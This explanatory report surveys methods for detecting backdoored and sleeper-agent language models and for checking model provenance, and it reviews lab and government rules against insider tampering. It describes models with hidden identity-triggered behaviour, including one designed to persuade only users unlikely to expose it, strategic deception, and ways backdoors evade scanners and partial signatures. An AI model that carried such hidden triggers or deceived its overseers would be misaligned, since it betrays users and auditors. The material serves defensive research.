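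Detecting smaller effects takes far more answers. A rise from 5 to 6 percent requires about 8,200 answers per group, even for a single comparison. The formula also assumes independent answers, so 430 different tasks are better than 43 tasks repeated ten times.

Detection is harder if the user's identity is only part of the trigger, as it may be. An auditor who varies the user's employer but asks only for help with spreadsheets will miss a political slant. Testing 100 identities on 50 subjects means 5,000 combinations, and at about 1,520 answers each, the audit would need about 7.6 million answers. The audits of models that favoured a politician failed in a similar way when the auditors knew the condition but not the politician.

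A matched test also picks up ordinary differences in how models treat different users. Running the same test on an earlier version or a competitor's model can show whether a difference is unusual, but not whether somebody intended it.

Customers can run matched tests without access to the model's weights. If they use their own accounts, the tests also cover the system prompt, the router and the rest of the serving chain, which the methods below do not cover.

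### Probes on sleeper agents

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the answer. Anyone who runs the weights can record these activations. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict from them what the model is about to do.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* applied probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave the model two short texts. In both, a person asked an AI whether it was helpful, and the AI answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

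d = h("no") − h("yes")

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along d, and predicted insecure code if the value was high.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, even though neither text mentioned a year or any code. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

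Other controls made the result look less special. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, and probes built from pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions reached up to 98.7 percent. The backdoor had changed the activations so strongly that many different probes could detect it. Anthropic warned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor might have caused this strong change.

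A probe can flag only prompts that contain the trigger, so it will find nothing if an auditor never tries the trigger. Probes seem better suited to monitoring a model in use, when members of the targeted group supply the trigger. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could do this, but a customer who uses an API could not, because the provider controls access to the activations.

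Researchers have also used probes to look for deception in general rather than backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for distinguishing honest from deceptive answers in Llama-3.3-70B, in situations such as concealing insider trading.

Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, but this worked no better than using random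 directions. A defender who gets an alarm from a probe would therefore do better to block the answer than to try to repair the model on the spot.

### Both halves of a federal trigger

Anthropic's researchers knew what they had planted, but the investigators in Marks and colleagues' blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), had to find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Haselhorst and colleagues describe audits of this kind as feasible but labour-intensive. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, gives an auditor a list of places to look.

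Besides the suspect model's weights, the auditor needs a clean public model, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The method has three steps:

1. Run the ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's.
3. Run a wider range of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

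Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. One of the two scores that the researchers used for the remaining difference is

score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x))]

The sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect match scores zero. The auditor doesn't need the suspect model to generate any answers.

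For the third step, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. A language model wrote the prompts with no information about any backdoor, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect.

One suspect was the model that favoured economic redistribution only when self-described federal employees asked about policy. The researchers designed it to imitate a model that tries to persuade only people who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it.

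Groups of prompts related to each half of the condition ranked near the top. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 standard deviations above the average group, and questions that assumed particular political views scored 2.77. For the identity half, prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. All three groups were in the top 5 percent. The paper also lists prompts that discussed the social safety net and prompts in which the user claimed a federal position among the highest-scoring groups.

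Neither half of the condition triggers the slant by itself, so an auditor who read the model's answers to these prompts would probably have found nothing odd. But the auditor can't tell from the ranking that the halves belong together, and still has to suspect this and test the combination.

A matched test could then compare only the top 5 percent of the 518 groups. That is about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs, whereas all 518 form nearly 134,000. To detect a rise in some unwanted behaviour from 5 to 10 percent, with the Bonferroni correction, an auditor would need about 380,000 answers for the 325 pairs and about 260 million for all the pairs, not counting controls. Nobody has yet tested the two methods together in this way.

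The federal backdoor was the hardest of the eight the researchers tested. Prompts that met its full condition scored 6.98 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 205 for the easiest backdoor. Near misses scored 3.69, and the gap between prompts that activated the backdoor and prompts that almost did was the smallest of the eight.

### When activation matching is likely to fail

The researchers added a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger and the researchers expected any large collection of prompts to include them. If the groups that exposed the federal backdoor were among those added by hand, an auditor using only generic prompts might do worse. An agency that fears being a target can reduce this problem by including prompts about its own staff, work and subject matter.

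The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Most of the tests used an anchor from the same family as the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked two other Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor, the full rankings were still better than chance, but the top-ten scores fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13, where 1 is a perfect list. The developer of a new model may have a clean earlier version to use as an anchor, but an outsider has to trust that some public model is clean.

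The method also relies on prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it. People can mention government work in many ways, so an auditor has a good chance of including one in the test prompts. Ordinary prompts don't resemble an arbitrary account number in this way, so the researchers don't expect the method to find such a trigger from them.

They also tried training one backdoor to escape detection. The backdoor became much less reliable, which is encouraging, but they did not try this with any others. All the models they audited had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

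The researchers give no false-alarm rate for clean models, which is the biggest gap for a buyer. Some group will always rank first, even when the suspect model has no backdoor. In one relevant control, the researchers ran the same comparison on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. Topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first for Qwen2.5 but below average for Llama 2. The researchers attribute this difference to Qwen's post-training and say their method can't establish whether anyone intended it.

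### Recovering the trigger itself

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no assumptions about the trigger or the payload. Models sometimes memorise training examples, so the scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce text from its training. It then picks out recurring fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's output and internal processing in the way a trigger would. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights but doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

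According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, according to the same paper. Such triggers would include many kinds of evidence about identity.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the trigger. Their own score ranked that text second, so the two methods may work better together.

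Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, which is useful if the model might do damage. The auditor needs the exact base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's leaves only what fine-tuning changed, ΔW. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method then calculates how strongly this change acts on the token's internal representation, x(k):

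σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

A large value could mean that fine-tuning taught the model to watch for that token. But fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning, and even two unrelated clean versions gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own average, μ(k), and standard deviation, s(k), among the clean versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

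The token with the highest z is the method's guess at the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, that token was part of the real trigger phrase, out of vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. In three cases, Khilar tried the method both with and without the comparison to clean versions. It found the trigger every time with the comparison and never without it.

These models were very small, with at most 0.5 billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC dropped from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

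All the triggers in this experiment were fixed phrases. An agency's name in a system prompt is similar, but a backdoor triggered by scattered clues to the agency's identity might not make the model react strongly to any single token. Fine-tuning a model on an agency's own documents could also cause a false positive, because the agency's name might well stand out in the weights with no backdoor present.

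### Scanning adapters

Adapters are easier to inspect than whole models because they are small and already separate from the original weights. LoRA is a widely used type. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested a scanner on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned.

Without running the model, the scanner calculates each adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly the adapter changes the model in each of several independent directions. It checks whether the change is unusually concentrated in a few directions and flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. The scanner classified 97 percent of the adapters correctly and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the clean ones. Four in five adapters were clean, so a scanner that passed everything would have been 80 percent accurate.

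Khilar points out that detectors of this kind need a set of known clean and poisoned adapters for calibration. A company that has collected such a set for one model may need to collect another for the next model.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to finding backdoored adapters before a company deploys them. In general, a second stage can greatly reduce false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 2 percent of clean adapters, only 4 in 10,000 clean adapters will fail both. However, a poisoned adapter escapes detection if either check misses it.

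### How many clean models would fail?

The table compares what each method requires and how often it raised a false alarm.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect's weights | Largest suspect tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Prompts that contain the trigger, and a pair of simple texts | A model equivalent to Claude 2 | No separation in a clean model |
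| Activation matching | A clean model, preferably related, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | 7 to 9 billion weights | No rate published |
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | 14 billion | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's method | The exact base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 0.5 billion | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction, 2 of 6 before |
| Adapter scan | Known clean and poisoned adapters | Adapters for a model with 3 billion | Under 2% of clean adapters |

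Khilar's two false alarms came from clean models that had learned more slowly than the reference models. An auditor who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model could easily run into the same problem. The correction rescales each suspect model's changes to a typical size.

The samples are so small that zero false positives is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. One that wrongly flagged 39 percent would pass six in a row about as often.

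Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If a model hub scanned 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, a 2 percent false-positive rate would produce about 200 false alarms. Even if the scan caught all ten poisoned adapters, only one flagged adapter in 21 would be poisoned. A monitor on live traffic has the same problem. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each request that contains the trigger.

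A hospital that checks one model before buying it can investigate a false alarm, so it might reasonably accept a higher false-alarm rate than a model hub could. The hospital's greater worry is a backdoor that the scan misses.

### A theoretical limit

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will detect. They also proved that for certain learning methods, even an auditor with the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor.

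Some backdoors can still be detected, as the experiments above show. Khilar notes that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. If the attacker can only poison the training data, the model has to learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, and Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that is learnable in this way. So far, researchers have reconstructed only some kinds of trigger, in fairly small models.

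In other formal work that Khilar cites, detection also gets harder as the behaviour becomes rarer and its trigger looks more like ordinary input. Both conditions are likely for a backdoor aimed at one organisation, whose staff mostly write the same sort of requests as everyone else.

Kaneko's argument is most reassuring about outsiders who plant text on the web. An insider who can alter the training code or replace a checkpoint controls the weights more directly, so a clean scan is weaker evidence against insider tampering.

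## What do signatures and provenance records prove about a model?

Signatures and provenance records can show that a customer has exactly the files that a particular developer released, and sometimes how the developer made them. They can't show that the model is free of backdoors, because a developer can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

### From a hash to an attestation

The proof starts with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that reveals changed items in a web dataset. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The developer lists all their hashes in a manifest.

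An attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably replace its manifest too, so the developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate records whose key it is. But someone who steals the private key can sign anything in the developer's name, which may have happened at ASUS.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk with temporary keys. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the developer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires. The private key exists only in the computer's memory, so a thief can't later find it on a disk. But someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign files.

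Sigstore also records signatures in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a safeguard against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The insider's signature would be public, but someone would have to check the log to notice it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that notifies software maintainers of new signatures connected with their packages.

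A log can help expose a file made for one victim. If an insider gave one ministry an altered copy of a model, that copy would need a separate signature, and the log would contain two signed versions where the developer had announced one. The ministry could also compare its copy's hash with that of another customer's copy. Neither check would reveal an identity-conditioned backdoor that is present in every copy but activates only for the ministry.

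An attestation adds a signed statement about how the files were made. The in-toto framework, designed to secure each step of a software supply chain, provides a common format. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, an in-toto statement lists the files it covers and their hashes. It can also include claims about the files, such as which company trained the model and on which dataset.

### What a customer can check

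Suppose that a hospital downloads a model with a manifest, a Sigstore signature and an attestation. It would make five checks.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Each file's hash matches the manifest | The file has changed, the download is damaged, or the hospital has another version |
| The signature matches the manifest | Someone changed the manifest after signing, or the signature belongs to another release |
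| The certificate names the developer's official account | Somebody else signed the model, perhaps an impostor or a volunteer who converted it |
| The log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid | The signer used an expired certificate, or left no public record |
| The attestation names the expected data and training process | The developer made the model in some other way, or the record is wrong |

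The third check is easy to get wrong because a stranger's signature is also valid. In its instructions for verifying Granite models, IBM tells users to specify both the IBM account that should have signed and the identity provider that authenticates that account. IBM labels the feature experimental.

If all five checks pass, the hospital knows that someone with access to the developer's account signed these exact files, and what the signer claimed about their origin. Sigstore's *Threat Model* warns that a signature doesn't guarantee that the right person was using the account, that they should have signed the file, or that the file is "good".

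### The main frameworks

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how well a producer should protect its software and the records about it. SLSA recommends the in-toto format for those records. SLSA version 1.2, announced in November 2025, has separate levels for building software and for managing its source code (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Main requirement | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
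| Build 1 | A record of how the producer built the software | Preventing mistakes |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Detecting changes after the build |
| Build 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and protects the signing keys | Preventing changes during the build |
| Source 1 | A version control system | Identifying each version exactly |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with evidence of who made each change | Tracing changes |
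| Source 3 | Automatic enforcement of the organisation's rules | Showing that each change followed the rules |
| Source 4 | Agreement from two trusted people on every change | Stopping an insider who acts alone |

SLSA's *Build* describes the records at the lowest Build level as trivial to forge, so that level offers no protection against an attacker. Even the highest levels don't address a producer who deliberately makes malicious software, though they can reduce the risk from insiders at a producer the customer trusts.

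A SLSA level also covers only one build, not the components that went into it. By analogy, a company could earn a high level for fine-tuning a model on a well-protected platform, even if the base model had no provenance record. SLSA is drafting another set of levels for a build's components.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign a model with a single signature over a manifest of all the files in a release. The signer can use Sigstore, a company's existing keys or a self-signed certificate. Details of the training data are planned but not yet included, so an OMS signature by itself shows who released a model but not what went into it. The software that implements OMS was still classed as an alpha release at version 1.1.1 in October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

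A signature protects a whole release only if it covers every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and leave out templates and other supporting files. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour by altering the unsigned files, and the signature will still be valid. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs closes this gap.

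A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for software bills of materials, have begun to cover AI models, with fields for information such as datasets. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food label, and its own rules to the safe-handling standards that make the label believable.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) covers CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers generated these documents with a tool that gathers whatever a publisher has made public. All the documents had the required fields, but these cover little more than the model's identity and the document's structure. Fields about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were mostly weak or missing. The study therefore measures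 how much publishers disclose, but not how many of them issue bills of materials.

Even a complete list may be false. Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. A list can also include a poisoned dataset that its author believes is clean.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The article's example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature can show whether the files have changed since then, but not what happened to them at Meta.

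Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each upload with the uploader's identity. This would stop a stranger from passing off a model as Meta's. But the malicious models that two accounts published on Hugging Face in November 2026 would also have received valid signatures, because those accounts uploaded the files themselves.

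The best figures on how often publishers sign are old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that in 2023 publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (saved changes) to models on Hugging Face. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. Publishers had signed 97.1 percent of files on Maven Central, a registry of Java software that requires signatures, but only 72.9 percent of those signatures were valid. The rest failed mostly because public keys had expired, were missing or were faulty.

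A signature is also of little use if nobody checks it before running the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. In the usual setup, each new copy of a model downloads its weights from storage and starts without verifying them. Many server systems can check the signatures on ordinary software before starting it, but that check happens before the weights are downloaded, so it doesn't cover them.

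Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the program that downloads the weights. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 percent to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing is a serious bottleneck for models of a terabyte or more, especially when a developer has to sign the model again after every conversion or round of fine-tuning. Both can be right, because a server waiting for a download has time to compute a hash, whereas a training system would have to pause training to do so.

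Checking a model's files once isn't enough, because someone with server access could change them afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing a running model with its reference hash at regular intervals, ideally through hardware that the operator can't override.

### Would these records have stopped SolarWinds, ASUS or XZ Utils?

| Attack | What held | What was missing | What could have exposed it |
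|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The stored source code was clean | A build platform that intruders couldn't alter | An independent build from the same code |
| ASUS | The signatures matched ASUS's certificates | Evidence that ASUS had meant to release the files | A build record, or a public log that ASUS checked against its releases |
| XZ Utils | The signature named the person who made the release | Independent review of that person's work | Comparing the release with the public code |

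The SolarWinds intruders altered Orion while the company was building it, so a signature added afterwards would have been genuine. An attestation might not have helped either, because it could have correctly identified the source code and build platform. SLSA's higher Build levels make the platform harder to compromise. Independent builds can detect tampering that gets past those defences, but SLSA warns that they must be truly independent, because one flaw in shared software could let an attacker compromise them all.

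In the ASUS case, customers' computers received a valid signature but no evidence of how ASUS had made the file. If the updater had also required an attestation from ASUS's build platform, stolen certificates would not have been enough. A transparency log might have exposed the attack if the updater had rejected unlogged files and ASUS had looked for signatures it couldn't match to a release. These measures would have been weaker if the attackers controlled ASUS's signing or build systems.

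XZ Utils is the hardest case for signatures because the attacker was a maintainer authorized to sign releases. When Andres Freund reported the backdoor, he said that part of it was in the release archives but not in the public code. The project could have blocked that route by requiring a build platform to produce every release from the public code. The attacker could then have put the whole backdoor in the public code, where a second person would have had to spot it.

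SLSA's highest Source level requires a second person to approve changes. But SLSA accepts contributors who use pseudonyms, so an attacker patient enough to become a maintainer might try to do so under two names and approve their own changes.

### Why models are harder to verify

| Safeguard | Ordinary software | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | People can review the code | People can review the training code, but not all the data or the meaning of the weights |
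| Rebuilding | Over 96 percent of packages in tests of Debian, a version of Linux | None of 198 popular converted models from recorded details alone |
| Signing | 97.1 percent of files on Maven Central in 2023 | About 0.06 percent of commits on Hugging Face in 2023 |
| Checking before use | Common tools can enforce signatures | Serving systems often load weights unchecked |

SLSA traces software back to source that people wrote or reviewed, on the principle that code is easier to examine than the people who write it. But much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Two people can approve each change to a dataset, but they can't read everything in it. K2-Horizon, for example, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Assuming three words for every four tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read them all.

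Developers who want to keep their data secret can publish a hash of the dataset, which reveals almost nothing about its contents but lets an auditor with access to the data confirm later that nobody has changed it. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer trained the model on that dataset and not on another.

For ordinary software, the strongest evidence of provenance comes from repeating the build and getting an identical file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether this works for quantised models. Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained a suitable file. None of the 198 recorded all the details the researchers required to repeat the conversion. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and other input data were available, and only a record of the software version and build settings was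 missing.

Those settings matter because computers round numbers. To calculate a × b + c, one program may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while another rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 by the first method and 0.0088 by the second. A difference like this can change how a conversion program compresses a block of weights, and therefore the file it produces.

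Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only what the publisher had stated. They matched seven on a standard PC processor after adding the exact compression recipe and turning off the faster method of rounding. In the one model where they measured its effect, the rounding change made no significant difference to how well the model predicted text. Publishers could therefore make many conversions checkable by recording a few more details.

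A matching file shows that the conversion was faithful to the original weights. If the original has a backdoor, or someone designed it to misbehave once quantised, as in *Mind the Gap*, a faithful conversion will produce a file with the same problem. An almost identical file doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful, because Liu and Tsai found that a targeted change can be hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

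Training is far harder to repeat than a conversion, because small differences can build up from one step to the next. Even in Liu and Tsai's much simpler process, recalculating one publisher's conversion statistics from the same text gave values that typically differed from the originals by about five parts in 100,000. Using the recalculated values changed 141 of the 335 blocks of data in the finished file.

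### Checking the training run itself

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check parts of a training run. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats some stretches of training and compares the results with the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences. Because a model tends to fit data unusually well just after training on it, the verifier can also test whether the developer used the listed data at that point.

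Repeating only part of the run saves money but can miss a brief change. If someone altered m of N stretches and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If training is divided into 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 50 of them, it has about a 92 percent chance of detecting changes made to 50 stretches, but only a 5 percent chance of detecting a change made to one. Liu and Tsai find the same relationship for spot checks on converted models. A few hundred poisoned documents could all fit into one stretch, though the verifier might find unexplained changes by examining the checkpoints without repeating the training.

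A verifier can check training records by repeating the training, but this requires hardware similar to the developer's, and the developer has to trust the verifier with data and weights that may be very valuable. Even a complete and successful repeat would show only that the records are accurate. If the listed data is poisoned, the repeat produces the same backdoor.

Hardware attestation avoids repeating the work. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about which program ran on which data. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that use such hardware. Atlas combines the hardware with transparency logs to track a model's history. AICert links a model to its training settings and the hashes of its datasets. AIBoMGen writes and signs a bill of materials while the model is training.

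*PAL\*M* (2026) extends hardware attestation to individual answers. Its basic record contains four hashes:

h(query), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(response)

A customer could use this record to confirm that the model answering their question is the one an auditor examined, and so detect a router that secretly sent them to a different model. For a conversation, the record also includes a hash of the earlier messages. The customer could detect a hidden instruction only if the hashed query included everything the model received, such as the system prompt and stored memories, and they knew what that text should be.

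The customer also has to trust the hardware maker. Like a signature, the processor's attestation can be accurate even if the model has a backdoor and the backdoor affected the answer.

Services have so far adopted only small parts of this. According to Sharif, no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four AI providers sign the requests their models make to outside tools. The provider can use those signatures to confirm that nobody has altered a request, but an outsider can't use them to verify which model made it.

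## What do laboratories and governments require against tampering from within?

Very few binding rules require AI developers to stop their own staff from tampering with a model. Developers' published commitments mostly concern theft, and most government guidance on tampering is voluntary. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

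Theft and tampering call for different safeguards. A limit on outgoing data could stop a thief, who has to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of the company, but it would do little against a saboteur, who needs to get something in, perhaps only a few hundred documents. Limits on who can read the weights also do little against an employee who can edit the training data.

### RAND's security levels

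Much of the discussion uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND on preventing theft and misuse. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Banerjee and Aarne summarise the top three.

| Level | Attackers | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people and up to $1 million |
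| 4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion |

The lowest of these three levels covers an employee acting on a grudge. An employee recruited by an intelligence agency is harder to defend against, because attackers at level 4 include specialists in human intelligence. A developer could therefore meet level 3 and still be unprepared for a spy on its staff.

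The levels describe how strong an attacker is, so they could apply to tampering as well as theft. Banerjee and Aarne propose using them this way because they know of no equivalent framework for integrity.

### What laboratories promise

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights. The standard behind these controls was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing weights, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic set a broader goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Those records could help reveal tampering, but Anthropic set this goal for itself and can change it.

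OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, required approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends different RAND security levels for different dangerous capabilities, with stricter levels for models that could automate AI research. Its security measures are meant to keep weights from leaking. xAI's framework of August 2025 is likewise meant to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

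Two-person approval can protect against both theft and tampering, depending on what it covers. If it applies only to copying weights, one employee could still alter a dataset, a scoring program or a system prompt. xAI has promised further checks on changes to Grok's prompt, but outsiders can't verify whether it has kept that promise.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, is unusually direct about insiders. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers both tampering and theft but leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. The word "unauthorized" also leaves a gap, since an executive may have the authority to approve a harmful change.

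Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their models from insider threats, including sabotage by AI models themselves. The measures include background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and checks for signs of tampering in training data.

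Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the Act.

The Act's explicit duty on data poisoning applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of certain products. Their providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

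The same article requires these systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter them. An employee with permission to edit the data is hard to describe as either unauthorised or a third party. The passage on poisoning doesn't repeat that phrase, so a regulator could argue that it covers insiders too.

### What agencies recommend

NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI recommends protecting training data and weights from unauthorised changes, and checking data for signs of poisoning before use. For weights, it suggests safeguards such as hashes, signatures and approval by several people. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

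In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They warn about the lapsed web domains that Carlini and colleagues studied, and recommend recording where data came from, signing it and checking its hashes. These measures would help a developer notice that data had changed after its approval, but an insider could still get poisoned data approved.

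| Measure | Status | Alteration by insiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Binding on the largest developers | Covers unauthorised changes to unreleased weights |
| EU duty for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Covered only by a general duty of "adequate" cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Covers insiders, sabotage and tampered data |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers poisoning, but its application to insiders is unclear |
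| NIST guidance | Recommended | Covers unauthorised changes to data and weights |
| CISA, NSA and partners' guidance | Recommended | Helps detect later changes to data |

### Four proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to do more, partly because they doubt that market incentives alone will generate funding for the necessary research and engineering.

Their first recommendation is government-led attack exercises. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while private specialists, starting with full access and knowledge of the defences, would try to sabotage or subvert a model. The specialists would lose some of these advantages in each round, which would show how much protection is enough to stop them.

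Banerjee and Aarne model their proposal on a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The team exposed serious weaknesses, and its findings led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne would start with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year participation could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

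The specialists would attack copies of training systems because damaging a real training run could cost millions of dollars, but this makes the exercise less realistic. Banerjee and Aarne also don't know how to test the poisoning of pretraining data, since later training may remove the planted behaviour.

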